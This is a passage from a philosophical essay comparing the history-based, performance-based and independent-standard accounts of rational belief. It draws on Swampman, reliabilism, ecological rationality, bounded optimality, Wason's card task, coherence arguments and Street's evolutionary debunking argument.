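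On a more accommodating reply, Swampman can acquire functions by using his faculties. Under Garson's broader definition, a trait can get a function by persisting where its competitors did not. Garson intended this partly for neurons, some of which survive because of their effects while the brain prunes others. Swampman's brain could go through the same process, and he could learn by trial and error. But suppose this takes a week. If Swampman counts cars at the start and end of that week, using the same steps with equal success, the reply implies that only the second count is rational. The reply also works only for traits that have had competitors. If Swampman's arithmetic is perfect from the start, he never tries and rejects a worse method, so his best procedures may be the last to acquire functions.

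On the organisational theory of function, which Graham now prefers, a part needs no competitors to have a function. It gets its function by having helped to maintain the system it belongs to. Some of the blood that Swampman's heart pumps feeds the heart's own muscle, so pumping becomes its function after a few beats. A way of judging the speed of traffic can also acquire a function, since it helps to keep alive the brain that uses it.

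The drawback is that this theory ties its standard to self-maintenance. A comforting falsehood that gets Swampman to eat and sleep does more to maintain him than a true belief about prime numbers, so the theory doesn't explain why truth should matter more than comfort. Graham points out that it also allows that parts of an android, or of a society such as the population of South Korea, might have functions. Most importantly, the history it requires may be only a few minutes of one creature's life, and the shorter that history is, the less the theory differs from one about how the creature works now. Some past success is still required, which is why a stopped heart counts as failing to do its job, but good reasoning no longer needs an ancestry.

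### Reliability and the history of a belief

Goldman's test is whether a reliable process produced a belief, and it gives an attractive account of Swampman's position. Inference needs separate treatment because even a perfect inference can lead to a false conclusion if its premises are false. Goldman therefore requires that an inference usually produce true conclusions from true premises, and that the beliefs it starts from already be justified.

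Goldman described this theory as historical, and in one sense it is, because assessing the juror who was swayed by an accent requires tracing the belief back to its source. But the tracing stops at the process that produced the belief, so it doesn't matter that a bolt of lightning created Swampman's eyes and brain.

The theory is therefore compatible with Graham's view of Swampman's false memories and Sosa's view of the cars. Memory can reliably preserve beliefs, but Swampman's memory has nothing justified to preserve. When he counts the cars, he starts from what he sees. Distinguishing a belief's history from that of the process behind it gives a sensible answer in both cases without appealing to functions.

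This view does less well with abilities that seem to have the wrong sort of origin. In 1990 Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a device in his brain that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. He doesn't know about the device or why the beliefs occur to him. The process is reliable, yet most people hesitate to say that he knows the temperature. Graham excludes such cases by requiring that a person acquire a process in a way that gives it a function for that person.

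The man's ignorance seems a better explanation. Precise temperatures keep coming into his head without explanation, and a careful person would wonder why. If he compared them with a thermometer for a month and found that they always agreed, there would be little left to object to, although the device would have the same origin. This suggests that the problem was his lack of evidence that the process was reliable, and that Goldman's simple test is too generous, since the device was just as reliable before he checked.

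### Which process, and which environment

Reliability is a property of a kind of process, because a single event has no success rate, and every event belongs to many kinds. Suppose a woman looks through a wet window at dusk and believes that there is a fox at the end of the garden. Suppose also that people are right 98 percent of the time when they use their eyes, 80 percent when they identify an animal at dusk, and 55 percent when they do so through wet glass. She has done all three, and whether her belief is justified seems to depend on which description one picks. If the description fits only this occasion, the process is 100 percent reliable if she is right and 0 percent reliable if she is wrong. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this difficulty, the generality problem, in 1998.

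A natural answer to the generality problem is to use psychology to find out which routine the brain ran and what information it used. That rules out descriptions that mention the day of the week or the colour of the curtains. More than one description may remain, since the brain can run a general routine for recognising animals and a special one for poor light as part of the same act. A defender of the history view might pick the routine that selection favoured, but a procedure's past can also be described in several ways. The ancestors of rats can be described as avoiding food they had eaten before an illness, or as avoiding unfamiliar tastes they had encountered before an illness, and the same births and deaths may support both descriptions. The generality problem is serious, but it gives the history view no clear advantage.

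The environment raises a similar difficulty. People assume that a ball still exists when it rolls behind a sofa. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this habit produces mostly true beliefs in our world, but that we can easily imagine a world where it would not. In *Ending the Rationality Wars*, Samuels, Stich and Bishop conclude that a mechanism is reliable only relative to an environment or a range of information. They take two candidates for that range from the anthropologist Dan Sperber. A mechanism's actual domain is all the information in the agent's environment that it can take as input, and its proper domain is the information that its biological function is to process.

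A 1978 experiment illustrates the difference. Researchers asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely it was that someone who tested positive for a disease had it, given no other information about the person. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. If the test detects every real case, a group of 1,000 people will contain one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2 percent. Only 18 percent of respondents came close, while 45 percent answered 95 percent. Cosmides and Tooby later gave people a version that used counts, such as "50 out of every 1,000", and 76 percent got it right. They and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer explain the better result by arguing that our ancestors encountered such information as numbers of events and never as percentages.

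If that explanation is correct, humans have a mechanism for statistics that is accurate in its proper domain, but doctors have to use it on the percentages in medical journals, which fall outside that domain. Samuels and colleagues argue that the two sides disagree less than they suppose. Psychologists who document reasoning errors have made no claims about proper domains. Gigerenzer teaches doctors to convert percentages into counts, which can improve their diagnoses only if the ones they made from percentages were worse.

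The performance view has to measure a mechanism's reliability in its actual domain, or in some other environment that can be specified without appeal to history. It can't use the proper domain, because that depends on the function the mechanism was selected for. Someone about to rely on a procedure can easily specify the environment, because she knows roughly where she will use it. It is less clear what should determine the environment when nobody has a decision to make.

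Philosophers have tested the view on extreme environments. The victim in the vat reasons in a way that is unreliable there but would be reliable in an ordinary environment, and a strict supporter of the view will say that there is no further fact about how well she reasons. That seems to leave out the difference between her and another victim who believes whatever he likes. Goldman considered the reverse case, in which a kindly demon makes people's wishes come true, so that wishful thinking becomes reliable. One response he explored was to judge reliability only in environments that nobody had manipulated. But wishful thinking would seem no wiser if an unexplained regularity of nature made the wishes come true.

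### Ecological rationality

Gigerenzer and his colleagues have done more than anyone to turn the performance view into a research programme. They study heuristics, simple rules that use little information and calculation, and ask where each works. In 1999 Gigerenzer and Peter Todd defined a heuristic as ecologically rational to the degree that it is "adapted" to the structure of an environment. Samuels and colleagues note that Gigerenzer's emphasis on accuracy is close to reliabilism.

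One of these rules, the recognition heuristic, says that someone who is asked which of two cities is larger, and has heard of only one, should choose that one. Americans who used it on German cities did better than Germans, who had heard of too many of the cities for the rule to help. An invented example shows how recognising fewer cities can improve a person's score. There are 100 cities, which make 4,950 pairs. A recognised city is larger than an unrecognised one 80 percent of the time, and people who recognise both cities choose correctly 60 percent of the time. Someone who recognises all 100 therefore scores 60 percent. Someone who recognises only 50 can use the rule on 2,500 pairs and gets 2,000 right. She recognises both cities in 1,225 pairs and gets 735 right, and she guesses on the other 1,225 and gets about 612 right. Her total score is about 68 percent.

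The rule succeeds because fame is linked to size. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014), in *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, point out that advertisers exploit the rule by spending money on making a brand familiar rather than on the product. If advertising reduced the 80 percent in the example to 50, without changing the rule or its origin, the half-informed person would score 52 percent and the fully informed person would still score 60.

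The word "adapted" in the definition can mean that the rule suits an environment or that the environment shaped the rule. Only suitability counts on the performance view, but defenders of human reasoning often shift from one meaning to the other. Boudry and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of defence. They accept the kind that looks at where people actually reason, which needs no claim about evolution. For example, the Harvard question asked about a person chosen at random, but patients usually see a doctor because they have symptoms. Suppose that 200 in every 1,000 people tested have the disease. The same test will then give 200 true positives and 40 false ones, so a patient with a positive result has an 83 percent chance of being ill. A doctor who trusts positive results will usually be right in her clinic, though she would be badly wrong in a mass screening programme.

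Boudry and colleagues reject defences that excuse people's errors by pointing to conditions in which their ancestors would have been right. The psychologist Steven Pinker has defended the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a number which has not come up for a while is due, by arguing that it is rarely a fallacy in a world without casinos. After five days of rain, a change in the weather may really be more likely. Boudry and colleagues reply that it is still a fallacy in a world with casinos. An experienced gambler has all the evidence he needs that past spins do not affect the next one, and other gamblers feel the same temptation and resist it. They call excusing him on the ground that the habit was once useful a "locus shift", because it gives a person credit for good design that belongs, if anywhere, to evolution.

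This seems right, and it supports the performance view against the history view. But the casino example also shows that judging performance requires a measure. On a European roulette wheel, every ordinary bet loses on average 1/37 of the stake, so a gambler who bets 10 euros on an "overdue" number loses no more on average than one who bets 10 euros on his child's birthday. If the fallacy doesn't make him bet more, it costs him nothing, but his belief about the chances is still false. A supporter of the performance view can score the belief for accuracy and the bet for money, but must say which score a verdict of "irrational" refers to.

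Boudry and colleagues also think a person deserves credit for rationality only if she has some grasp of what she is trying to achieve and why her method might work. The performance view has no such requirement. Baseball players catch a high ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, and dogs do the same. Most players don't know they follow this rule, and they are poor at saying where a ball will land when they can't run towards it. Boudry and colleagues therefore consider the players neither rational nor irrational in this respect, because they follow the rule automatically.

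Someone who judges rationality by present performance can accept that understanding matters and explain why. People who know why a rule works can tell when it is about to fail. Some users of the recognition heuristic set it aside when they have good reason to think it will mislead them, and so do better than people who always follow it. On this view, understanding matters because it improves performance over a wider range of cases. That accounts for much of what Boudry and colleagues want, but it doesn't explain why a person should get credit for understanding in a case where it makes no difference to her success.

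### Bounded optimality

Ecological rationality identifies rules that work well but has no general definition of working as well as possible. Computer science has one. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) starts from the classical ideal of an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because computing which action to take uses up time. Much of artificial intelligence had settled for programs that eventually find the action that would have been right when they started. A chess program like this finds the correct move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

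It is tempting to add a supervisor that chooses the best amount of thinking for each decision. But the supervisor has to compute as well, and its problem is often harder than the original one. Russell and Subramanian therefore stop looking for the best action or the best deliberation and look for the best program. The definition of bounded optimality is:

l* = argmax V(Agent(l, M), E, U)

Here M is a machine, and l ranges over all the programs that M can run. Running l on M produces the behaviour Agent(l, M), a rule that gives an action for every possible sequence of observations. While the program is still calculating, the action may be to do nothing, but the environment E keeps changing. The utility function U assigns a value to what happens, and V is the average value that the agent achieves in E. "Argmax" selects the program with the highest V. That program, l*, is bounded-optimal for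 M, E and U.

Suppose a hospital computer must classify incoming cases before a deadline and has room for only one of two programs. An exact method finishes in time in 30 percent of cases and is then always right. A quick rule always finishes in time and is right in 80 percent of cases. If a correct answer in time is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the exact method scores 0.3 and the quick rule 0.8, so the quick rule is bounded-optimal. The hospital then buys a faster machine, on which the exact method finishes in time in 90 percent of cases and scores 0.9, while the quick rule still scores 0.8. The quick rule is no longer bounded-optimal, although its code and history have not changed.

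The other terms in the definition also matter. If a wrong answer does harm worth −3 and a missing answer still counts as 0, the quick rule scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the exact method is better even on the slow machine. If the machine had room for both programs, it could run the exact method and use the quick rule whenever time ran out. With wrong answers counted as 0, and assuming the quick rule does equally well on the difficult cases, this would score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 on the slow machine and 0.98 on the fast one. The better of the two original programs may therefore be far from the best program the machine could run.

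Under this definition, an agent does not have to follow any rules of logic to be rational. For Russell and Subramanian, what an agent does matters most, and reasoning is useful so far as it helps the agent do the right thing. The definition also makes the generality problem easier to resolve for computer programs, because the procedure under assessment is the program itself, which one can read.

The line between machine and program is less clear in brains. The timid hunter goes out only because he overestimates his chances. If his timidity is a fixed part of the machine, the best program he can run may be one that overestimates his chances. If his timidity is part of the program, a better program would combine an accurate estimate with more courage. If every fact about the hunter is part of the machine, only one program can run on it, so that program is optimal whatever it does.

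The computer scientist Sanmay Das, who thinks bounded optimality is the right goal, raises two other difficulties. The definition requires a set of problems that the agent can expect to face, and it is not obvious how to choose them. Finding the best program is also usually too hard to compute. Russell and Subramanian did find provably optimal programs for a simple class of machines, and illustrated their results with an automated mail-sorting facility, but nobody could do the same for a human brain. The second difficulty is tolerable, since one can often tell that one program is better than another without knowing which is best.

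The choice of problems is a greater difficulty, as Garcia's rats show. In the earlier example, avoiding harmless food meant a loss of 1 unit and eating poisonous food a loss of 100, so avoidance is the better policy whenever more than 1 in 101 suspect foods is poisonous. In the laboratory none was poisonous, so the best program for a rat that lives only there is to keep eating. In the wild, by assumption, one in ten was poisonous, so avoidance is much better. For a rat that might fall ill in either place, avoidance is better as long as at least one illness in ten happens in the wild. To judge a rat's performance, we therefore have to decide which of these environments to count.

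### What selection would keep and what it kept

If a contest tried every program that a machine can run in the same environment and kept the one with the highest average score, the winner would be the bounded-optimal program. In this sense, the procedure that performs best is one that selection would keep, which may be part of the history view's appeal. But a program can be bounded-optimal even if no such contest ever took place. Swampman's way of counting cars would do as well in the contest as Davidson's, although only Davidson's had ancestors that competed.

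Real selection also differs from the imaginary contest. It can act only on variants that happen to arise, and Boudry and colleagues note that it can get stuck with a fairly good design because every small change makes things worse, even when a larger change would be an improvement. It also favored variants that spread their genes in past environments, and what spreads genes can differ from what is good for the animal. A bee that dies stinging an intruder may help copies of its genes survive in its sisters, but the bee itself doesn't benefit. A fair contest today might therefore reject something that selection kept.

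A defender of the history view could answer the Swampman case by saying that a procedure is rational if it would survive selection. This gives the right answer about the cars, but it no longer makes rationality depend on history. A program would survive the contest because of its score, and it has that score whether or not anyone holds the contest.

Still, the score can show that something is wrong without showing the cause. Suppose the hospital's program begins to misclassify cases. The cause could be a damaged file or a change in the patients. To find out which, the technicians need to know what the program was written to do and how it worked when it was doing that. If the file is damaged, they can restore the old copy, and if the patients have changed, they will need a new program.

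## The view that the standard depends on neither origin nor success

The hospital's technicians could also examine their program without looking at its score or its history. They could print out the steps it took to classify a case and check whether each one follows from the information before it. A step that doesn't follow would be a mistake even if the classification turned out to be right, and even if every earlier version of the program had contained the same step. On the independent-standard view, all reasoning can be criticized in this way. Defenders of the view have to say what standard the steps must meet and why anyone should care about meeting it.

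### What the card experiment measures

In Wason and Johnson-Laird's experiment, a person sees four cards, each with one half covered. The first shows a circle on its left half, the second a left half without a circle, the third a circle on its right half, and the fourth a right half without a circle. The person has to say which covered halves she must see to find out whether, on these cards, a circle on the left always comes with a circle on the right. The answer is the first and the fourth, because only those could have a circle on the left and none on the right. The third card can't break the rule, because it has a circle on the right whatever is on its left.

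Only five of the 128 students chose correctly. The most common mistakes were asking for the first and third cards, or for the first alone. Some people then uncovered the first and fourth cards and found a circle under each cover. They agreed that the fourth card broke the rule, but still insisted that they had only needed to see the first.

Results like these show what Stich thinks is lost when "evolved reasoning is rational" becomes true by definition. An examiner can mark the students' answers by knowing the rule and the cards, without knowing anything about the students' ancestors. If a biologist proved that the habit of asking for the first and third cards had spread by natural selection, the students who asked for them would still have overlooked the card that could prove the rule false. Likewise, the five successful students would still have been right even if they owed their answer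 to a rare mutation that had never been selected for.

People did far better on a version with envelopes, where the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp. Stich reports that 22 of 24 people got it right. The two tasks have the same logical form, so psychologists can mark them by the same standard and find out how much the subject matter affects people's reasoning.

A supporter of the performance view can agree with all these verdicts, because the logically correct choice is also the one that always catches a broken rule. The card experiment is therefore stronger evidence that good reasoning does not depend on its origin than that it does not depend on success.

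### Causes and justification

Quine's proposal to settle for psychology would keep the card experiment's record of what people conclude but give up the comparison with what they ought to conclude. Kim (1988), in *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology?"*, objects that causing a belief is different from supporting it. The smell of smoke causes one man to believe that his house is on fire, and a blow to the head causes the same belief in another. A psychologist might discover laws that explain both beliefs, but only the first man has evidence.

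Kim adds that the causal laws are certain to vary with how each species processes information, while how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis does not depend on who is considering it. He also asks why a philosopher who has given up on norms should turn to psychology rather than to hydrodynamics or ornithology.

Kim next argues that a psychologist who avoided all norms could not study beliefs. To find out what a person believes, an observer has to make sense of her words and behaviour together, and each belief gets its content partly from its relations to her other beliefs. Suppose a woman says "it's raining" but leaves her umbrella at home, expects the streets to be dry and hangs out her washing. A listener will eventually conclude that she means something else by those words. Kim infers that anyone who attributes beliefs has to keep asking which ones it would be reasonable for the person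 to hold.

Stich rejects a stronger version of this idea, Daniel Dennett's claim that we can describe people as having beliefs only if we assume that they are fully rational. Some people in the card experiment understood the instructions, clearly believed that they had to see the first and third cards, and defended that belief vigorously. Stich suggests that we attribute beliefs to others by assuming that they resemble us, which is why we can easily describe mistakes that we can imagine making. Kim requires only minimal rationality, so these people are not a counterexample to his claim. But if Stich's account is correct, observers compare the woman with themselves, not with a norm, and this argument of Kim's loses its main premise. The distinction between causing a belief and supporting it does not depend on whether Stich's account is correct.

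That distinction gives the independent-standard view only limited support, because a concept can be normative and still depend on natural facts. Kim wants a theory of justification to state its criteria in purely descriptive terms. He cites G. E. Moore, who denied that goodness was a natural property but held that whether a thing is good follows from its natural properties. By this test, Goldman is still doing normative epistemology, since he offers reliability as a criterion of justified belief. A defender of selected functions could offer selected function as a criterion in the same way. Kim has a good argument against removing "ought" from epistemology, but it is not an argument against using reliability or selected function to define how we ought to reason.

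Hilary Putnam attacked the rival accounts in a 1981 lecture at Berkeley, published as *Why Reason Can't Be Naturalized* (Putnam 1982). He first considers the view that reason is a capacity for discovering truths, that it evolved because it helped people survive, and that a belief is rational if this capacity produced it. He objects that "capacity" is too vague, since learning is also a capacity and it produces all our beliefs, including the irrational ones. A theorist like Graham can reply by naming narrower processes, but he then faces the generality problem.

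Defining reason instead as a capacity for forming beliefs that promote survival does not help. Cockroaches have existed for far longer than people, so by that measure whatever they have in place of beliefs would be more rational than all human knowledge. Putnam says that if physics led to a nuclear war that killed everyone, its theories would still have been rationally acceptable, and only our use of them would have been irrational.

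Putnam takes a more general argument from the philosopher Roderick Firth. We can identify truths only by assuming that the statements we find rationally acceptable are true. Reason will therefore look to us like a capacity for discovering truths whether or not it is one, so "reason discovers truths" has no real empirical content. This is a useful warning against presenting the general success of human reason as a finding of biology. However, it shows only that we could not detect a general failure of reason by using reason. It does not follow that reason couldn't fail, unless truth is simply what reason would accept in good enough conditions, which Putnam believed but many of his opponents do not.

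His case against reliability does not depend on that theory of truth. Suppose that Tibetan Buddhism is true and that the Dalai Lama is infallible on matters of faith and morals. A follower believes everything he says on those matters, and her only argument for his infallibility is that he claims it. Her method is 100 percent reliable, so her beliefs are rational by Goldman's simple test, but she has no good reason for any of them. Lehrer's man with the temperature device was in the same position before he compared his beliefs with a thermometer.

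This is better evidence for the independent-standard view than the card experiment, because the follower's success is already perfect and her reasoning is still flawed. A defender of the performance view can correctly point out that the habit of believing people who vouch for themselves would do badly with almost anyone else, which may explain why we distrust it. But this reply changes the procedure being assessed from "believe the Dalai Lama" to "believe anyone who claims to be infallible", and the performance view gives no clear reason to prefer the second description.

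### Norms as engineering advice

Putnam read *Epistemology Naturalized* as a proposal to abandon justification and good reasons, although he reports that Quine repeatedly denied in conversation wanting to exclude norms. Putnam thought such a proposal would refute itself, because anyone who makes it is committed to its being correct in some substantial sense, and he concluded that "there is no eliminating the normative".

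By 1990 Quine had published the view that normative epistemology is "a chapter of engineering", which Christopher Hookway examines in *Naturalism and Rationality*. Someone who wants to know the temperature of a liquid can test the available thermometers and ought not to use an unreliable one. The "ought" comes from her aim together with a fact about the thermometer. The philosopher Larry Laudan treats the rules of scientific method in the same way. He takes "Avoid ad hoc modifications" to be short for "if you want to develop risky conjectures, avoid ad hoc hypotheses". Whether that is good advice depends on whether ad hoc hypotheses hinder the development of risky conjectures, and the history of science can provide evidence about that.

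On this account, engineers of belief do not have to accept what evolution gave them. Quine compared correcting bad reasoning to surgically repairing hernias, since both remedy bad side effects of natural selection. Statistical theory, for instance, corrects the gambler's fallacy. He also refused to say that natural selection entitles us to rely on induction. He thought we are "bound" to rely on it because of the way our nerves are wired, but that nature could change course tomorrow.

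The engineering account also challenges the independent-standard view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalized Epistemology* reports Philip Kitcher's complaint that philosophers who favour certain principles often only spell out their own conception of rationality. Kitcher thinks the principles are good only if they help people attain their epistemic ends, and that finding this out takes empirical work. It would indeed be hard to explain why people should follow a norm if following it brought nobody closer to truth, understanding or any other goal.

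But advice about means presupposes an end, so the engineer also needs an account of which ends to have. Quine's remarks about prediction don't supply one. According to *Naturalism and Rationality*, he thought successful prediction was the checkpoint of science, not its goal. Scientists may be after understanding or technology, but they reject a theory whose predictions fail. Quine compared prediction to runs and outs in baseball, which decide the game. He did not regard the checkpoint as a norm, because it defines which game people are playing. It therefore gives someone who would rather be comforted no reason to do science.

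Hookway, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, finds it surprising that neither Quine nor Laudan seriously discusses how to choose cognitive ends. He suggests that the engineering account may cover this choice too. An inquirer often begins with a vague feeling that something doesn't make sense, and her first aim is to find a clear question. Experience can teach her how to look for one, so she is choosing a goal by reasoning about means.

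That is a fair description of how research starts, but the inquirer already wants to understand something. The optimistic hunter is a harder case. An engineer of belief could tell him how to estimate his chances accurately and also how to keep his spirits up. If he says he would rather keep his spirits up, the engineer has no further criticism. A defender of independent norms can still criticize his belief, because one success in five is evidence for a 20 percent chance whatever he prefers.

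People also seem to have reasons for belief when they have no relevant goal. A passenger on a train sees the word "Leeds" on a stranger's ticket. She doesn't care where he is going, and believing that he is going to Leeds will not benefit her, but she has a good reason to believe it. One possible reply is that she has a general interest in being well informed, since nobody knows in advance which truths will be useful. That may explain why people form the habit of noticing such things, but it does not seem to explain why the ticket supports "Leeds" rather than "Bristol", since that support does not depend on her interests.

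### Coherence and the sure loss

Someone who believes in independent norms should be able to name some, and coherence is an obvious candidate. Suppose a woman has a credence (a degree of confidence from 0 to 1) of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. A bookmaker sells one ticket that pays 100 units if it rains and another that pays 100 if it does not. She values each ticket at 0.6 × 100 = 60, so she buys both at that price, for 120 in all. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she gets 100 back and loses 20 whether or not it rains.

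Probability theory requires her two credences to add up to 1. If they add up to less, the bookmaker can profit by buying the tickets from her instead. With a credence of 0.4 in each, she would sell him both tickets for a total of 80 and then have to pay out 100. Neither loss depends on the weather, where she lives or how her mind evolved.

People do make mistakes of this kind. Stich describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people personality sketches and asked how likely the person described was to belong to various groups. When a sketch made someone seem unlikely to be a lawyer but likely to be a Republican, people thought it moderately likely that he was a Republican lawyer. They therefore considered him more likely to be a Republican lawyer than a lawyer. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that people judge how well the sketch fits each stereotype and then average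 the results. With made-up figures of 20 percent for "lawyer" and 80 percent for "Republican", the average is 50 percent. A person with those opinions would pay 50 for a ticket on "Republican lawyer" and sell a ticket on "lawyer" for 20. That leaves her down 30, and she can't win it back, because whenever her own ticket pays out she has to pay the same amount on the one she sold.

The bets are better interpreted as exposing a fault that the woman who buys both rain tickets already has. She pays 120 for something she can see is worth exactly 100, because she values the same thing differently when it comes in two parts. She would have this fault even if she refused to bet. If losing money were the whole objection to incoherence, it would be an objection from lack of success, and it would apply only to people who meet a bookmaker able to exploit them.

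Her credences are also further from the truth than they need to be. If whatever happens has the value 1 and whatever does not happen has the value 0, the error of a credence can be measured as the square of its distance from that value. Whether or not it rains, her total error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while a credence of 0.5 in each would give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. This argument does not involve a bookmaker, but it does rely on a kind of success, closeness to the truth. Supporters of the performance view can therefore accept coherence as a norm that improves performance in every environment. They and defenders of independent standards disagree mostly about why this norm holds.

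Coherence is also far from sufficient for rationality. A man who is certain that his neighbour's cat controls the tides can be perfectly coherent if he adjusts his other beliefs to match. Coherence doesn't settle what to do when beliefs conflict, either. Suppose someone believes that a shop is open if its lights are on, and that its lights are on, but then finds it closed. She can't consistently keep all her beliefs, but she could give up the general rule or decide that she saw a reflection in the window. To choose well, she has to consider her reasons for each belief.

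### Responding to reasons

In an experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and a colleague, which Stich also describes, people failed to respond to a loss of evidence. The experimenters asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from false ones, and told them as they went along that they were doing much better than average, about average or much worse. Afterwards the experimenters explained that they had made up these reports, and showed each person the instruction sheet that had assigned him to his group. The "success" group still rated their ability well above the average group's rating of its own, and the "failure" group still rated theirs lower.

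Each of these people had formed an opinion of themselves for a reason, learned that the reason was worthless, and kept much of the opinion. On this version of the independent-standard view, that was irrational, because a rational person's beliefs change when her reasons for them do. The opinions may still have been coherent, and some may have been correct, since a few members of the "success" group were probably good at the task.

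This view gives a natural account of the woman in the vat. She responds to her experiences as a sensible person outside the vat would, and she would change her mind if they changed. The other victim, who believes whatever he likes, does not respond to his experiences. We can therefore say that she reasons better than he does, without mentioning the functions of her faculties or how reliable they would be in another environment. Swampman's counting also meets the standard, because his answer depends on the cars he sees.

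The engineering account has trouble explaining this sort of responsiveness. Hookway observes in *Naturalism and Rationality* that a person who believes that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man has no choice but to believe that Socrates is mortal. She does not experience this as a mere physical push, because she also ought to believe it. She does not first consult a rule about how to reach her goals, and such a rule would be useless to her unless she could already see that the rule and a goal together give her a reason to act.

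It is harder to say what counts as a reason. Richard Nisbett and Ross, whom Stich quotes, repeat an anthropologist's report that the Azande of central Africa treated ringworm with fowl excrement, and they explain the treatment by the resemblance between the two. If they are right, people who used the remedy took the resemblance as a reason to expect it to work. Stich allows that matching causes to effects by resemblance may usually have given the right answer in some sufficiently primitive setting. He thinks Goldman would have to call the habit rational there, but he is less sure that it would be. His doubt seems reasonable, and anyone who shares it needs a way to decide which considerations really are reasons.

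### Reflective equilibrium

L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that a theory of how to reason rests on intuitions, meaning people's immediate and untutored inclinations to judge a particular piece of reasoning right or wrong. The theorist looks for the simplest set of principles that agrees with most of these judgements, and treats the few that don't fit as exceptions. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium, and use the same method in ethics.

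Cohen concluded from this that no experiment could show that normal people are fundamentally irrational. He argued that psychologists who want to describe people's basic competence in reasoning, as opposed to slips caused by tiredness or a poor memory, have to start from the same intuitions used to work out how people ought to reason, and simplify them in the same way. The two theories will therefore have the same principles. Cohen compared reasoning with language. English speakers make grammatical mistakes every day, but it makes little sense to suppose that English speakers in general have the wrong grammar for English.

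Stich replies that the comparison with grammar counts against Cohen. French, English and Korean speakers have different grammars, so people might well have different competences in reasoning too, and Stich thinks the experiments make this extremely plausible. Cohen's method would then produce several theories of how to reason. This is harmless for languages, because nobody needs to know which grammar is correct for human beings, but people who disagree about what follows from the evidence can't all be right.

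Cohen could say that each person's principles are right for that person. Stich answers that if someone reasons stupidly in accordance with his basic competence, his competence is stupid too. Cohen could instead let the majority decide, but most people probably ignore regression to the mean. If an exam score depends partly on luck, the students who come top in one exam will usually do less well in the next, because some of them were lucky the first time. Many people look for a special cause of the drop, such as complacency. If most people do this, the majority reasons badly.

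Stich prefers a version that he and Nisbett proposed in 1980, in which the considered principles of experts set the standard. This fits how people behave. Someone who at first finds regression to the mean absurd will usually start to distrust that intuition after learning that statisticians accept the principle. The view also lets psychologists mark the students in the card experiment by the standard of logicians. Stich finds this encouraging because people can improve their reasoning through education.

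But astrology has had experts too. If we trust statisticians and not astrologers, presumably it is because statisticians have better arguments or results, and then those arguments or results are what make their principles good. Expert agreement seems more like evidence of a correct standard than the standard itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Hilary Kornblith's related worry that philosophers who design standards of knowledge to fit what people already believe are merely congratulating themselves. He has a point, although the search for equilibrium can also force people to give up judgements they were sure of, as it does with students of statistics.

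### Selection and our sense of what is reasonable

The judgements we start from also have a history, whoever makes them. Nearly everyone thinks that if a fruit has nourished people fifty times, it will probably nourish them again. People who took the fifty meals as a sign that the next one would kill them would soon have starved. Quine, as quoted by Hookway, wrote that creatures with bad inductive habits have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". He did not mean this as a justification of induction. Other philosophers have used the same kind of history to argue that independent standards, if there were any, would be impossible for us to know.

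Sharon Street made this argument about reasons for belief in *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009), three years after making a similar one about values. She argues against realists, who hold that some considerations are reasons for belief regardless of anyone's attitudes. Street asks how these facts about reasons are related to the natural selection that shaped our judgements about them. If they are unrelated, it would be an astonishing coincidence for our judgements to match the facts, and realists ought to doubt nearly all of those judgements. Realists could instead say that grasping these facts helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but that is a biological hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better.

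In the fruit example, people who expected the fruit to nourish them ate it and lived because it did nourish them. To explain why their habit of expectation spread, a biologist has to mention the fruit, the habit and the people's survival. Saying that the earlier meals were also a *reason* for the expectation adds nothing to the explanation. Street concludes that we should give up realism and accept that what counts as a reason depends on the attitudes of those who have reasons.

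A realist can reply, much as Thomas Nagel does in *The Last Word* (1997), that any argument against trusting our judgements about reasons uses those judgements. For example, we judge that fossils and genes are good reasons to believe that humans evolved. If evolution discredited such judgements, it would also discredit the case for evolution. This reply is strong against someone who concludes that we know nothing about reasons, but weaker against Street, who concludes that realism is false. She can say that realism would lead to scepticism, that scepticism is absurd, and that we should therefore reject realism and go on trusting the fossil evidence.

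Another reply is that the match between our judgements and the facts need not be a coincidence, even if the facts did not cause the judgements. David Enoch's *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism* (2010) defends realism about values in this way. If survival is at least somewhat good, then selection pushed our ancestors towards some correct judgements about value when it pushed them to value whatever helped them survive. The version for belief is, if anything, more plausible. Suppose that a consideration is a reason to believe something when it makes the belief likely to be true. If selection favoured people who expected the right things from fruit, it favoured people who responded to signs that indicated what the fruit would do. Their judgements about reasons would then be mostly correct, although facts about reasons never affected them.

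Street's supporters can object that the realist has assumed a link between reasons and likely truth, which is itself a judgement about reasons that selection may have shaped. The objection is correct, but it is unclear how damaging it is. We can't check our eyesight without at some point relying on it, and few people conclude that they should stop trusting it. The realist's reply does create a problem for the independent-standard view. It explains our grasp of reasons by tying them to likely truth, which is the standard used in the performance view, and it depends on selection having favoured true beliefs. Stich denies that selection generally does this, and Plantinga has argued that a naturalist has no right to assume it.

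Giving up realism also creates a problem. If reasons depend on attitudes, then people who sincerely approved of expecting poison after fifty good meals would have a reason to expect it, and each person's principles would again be right for that person. A defender of Street's position might answer, adapting Kim's argument about the woman who says it is raining, that creatures whose expectations never followed their evidence would not have beliefs at all. That would rule out the most extreme cases, but not people who get most things right and have a settled approval of the gambler's fallacy.

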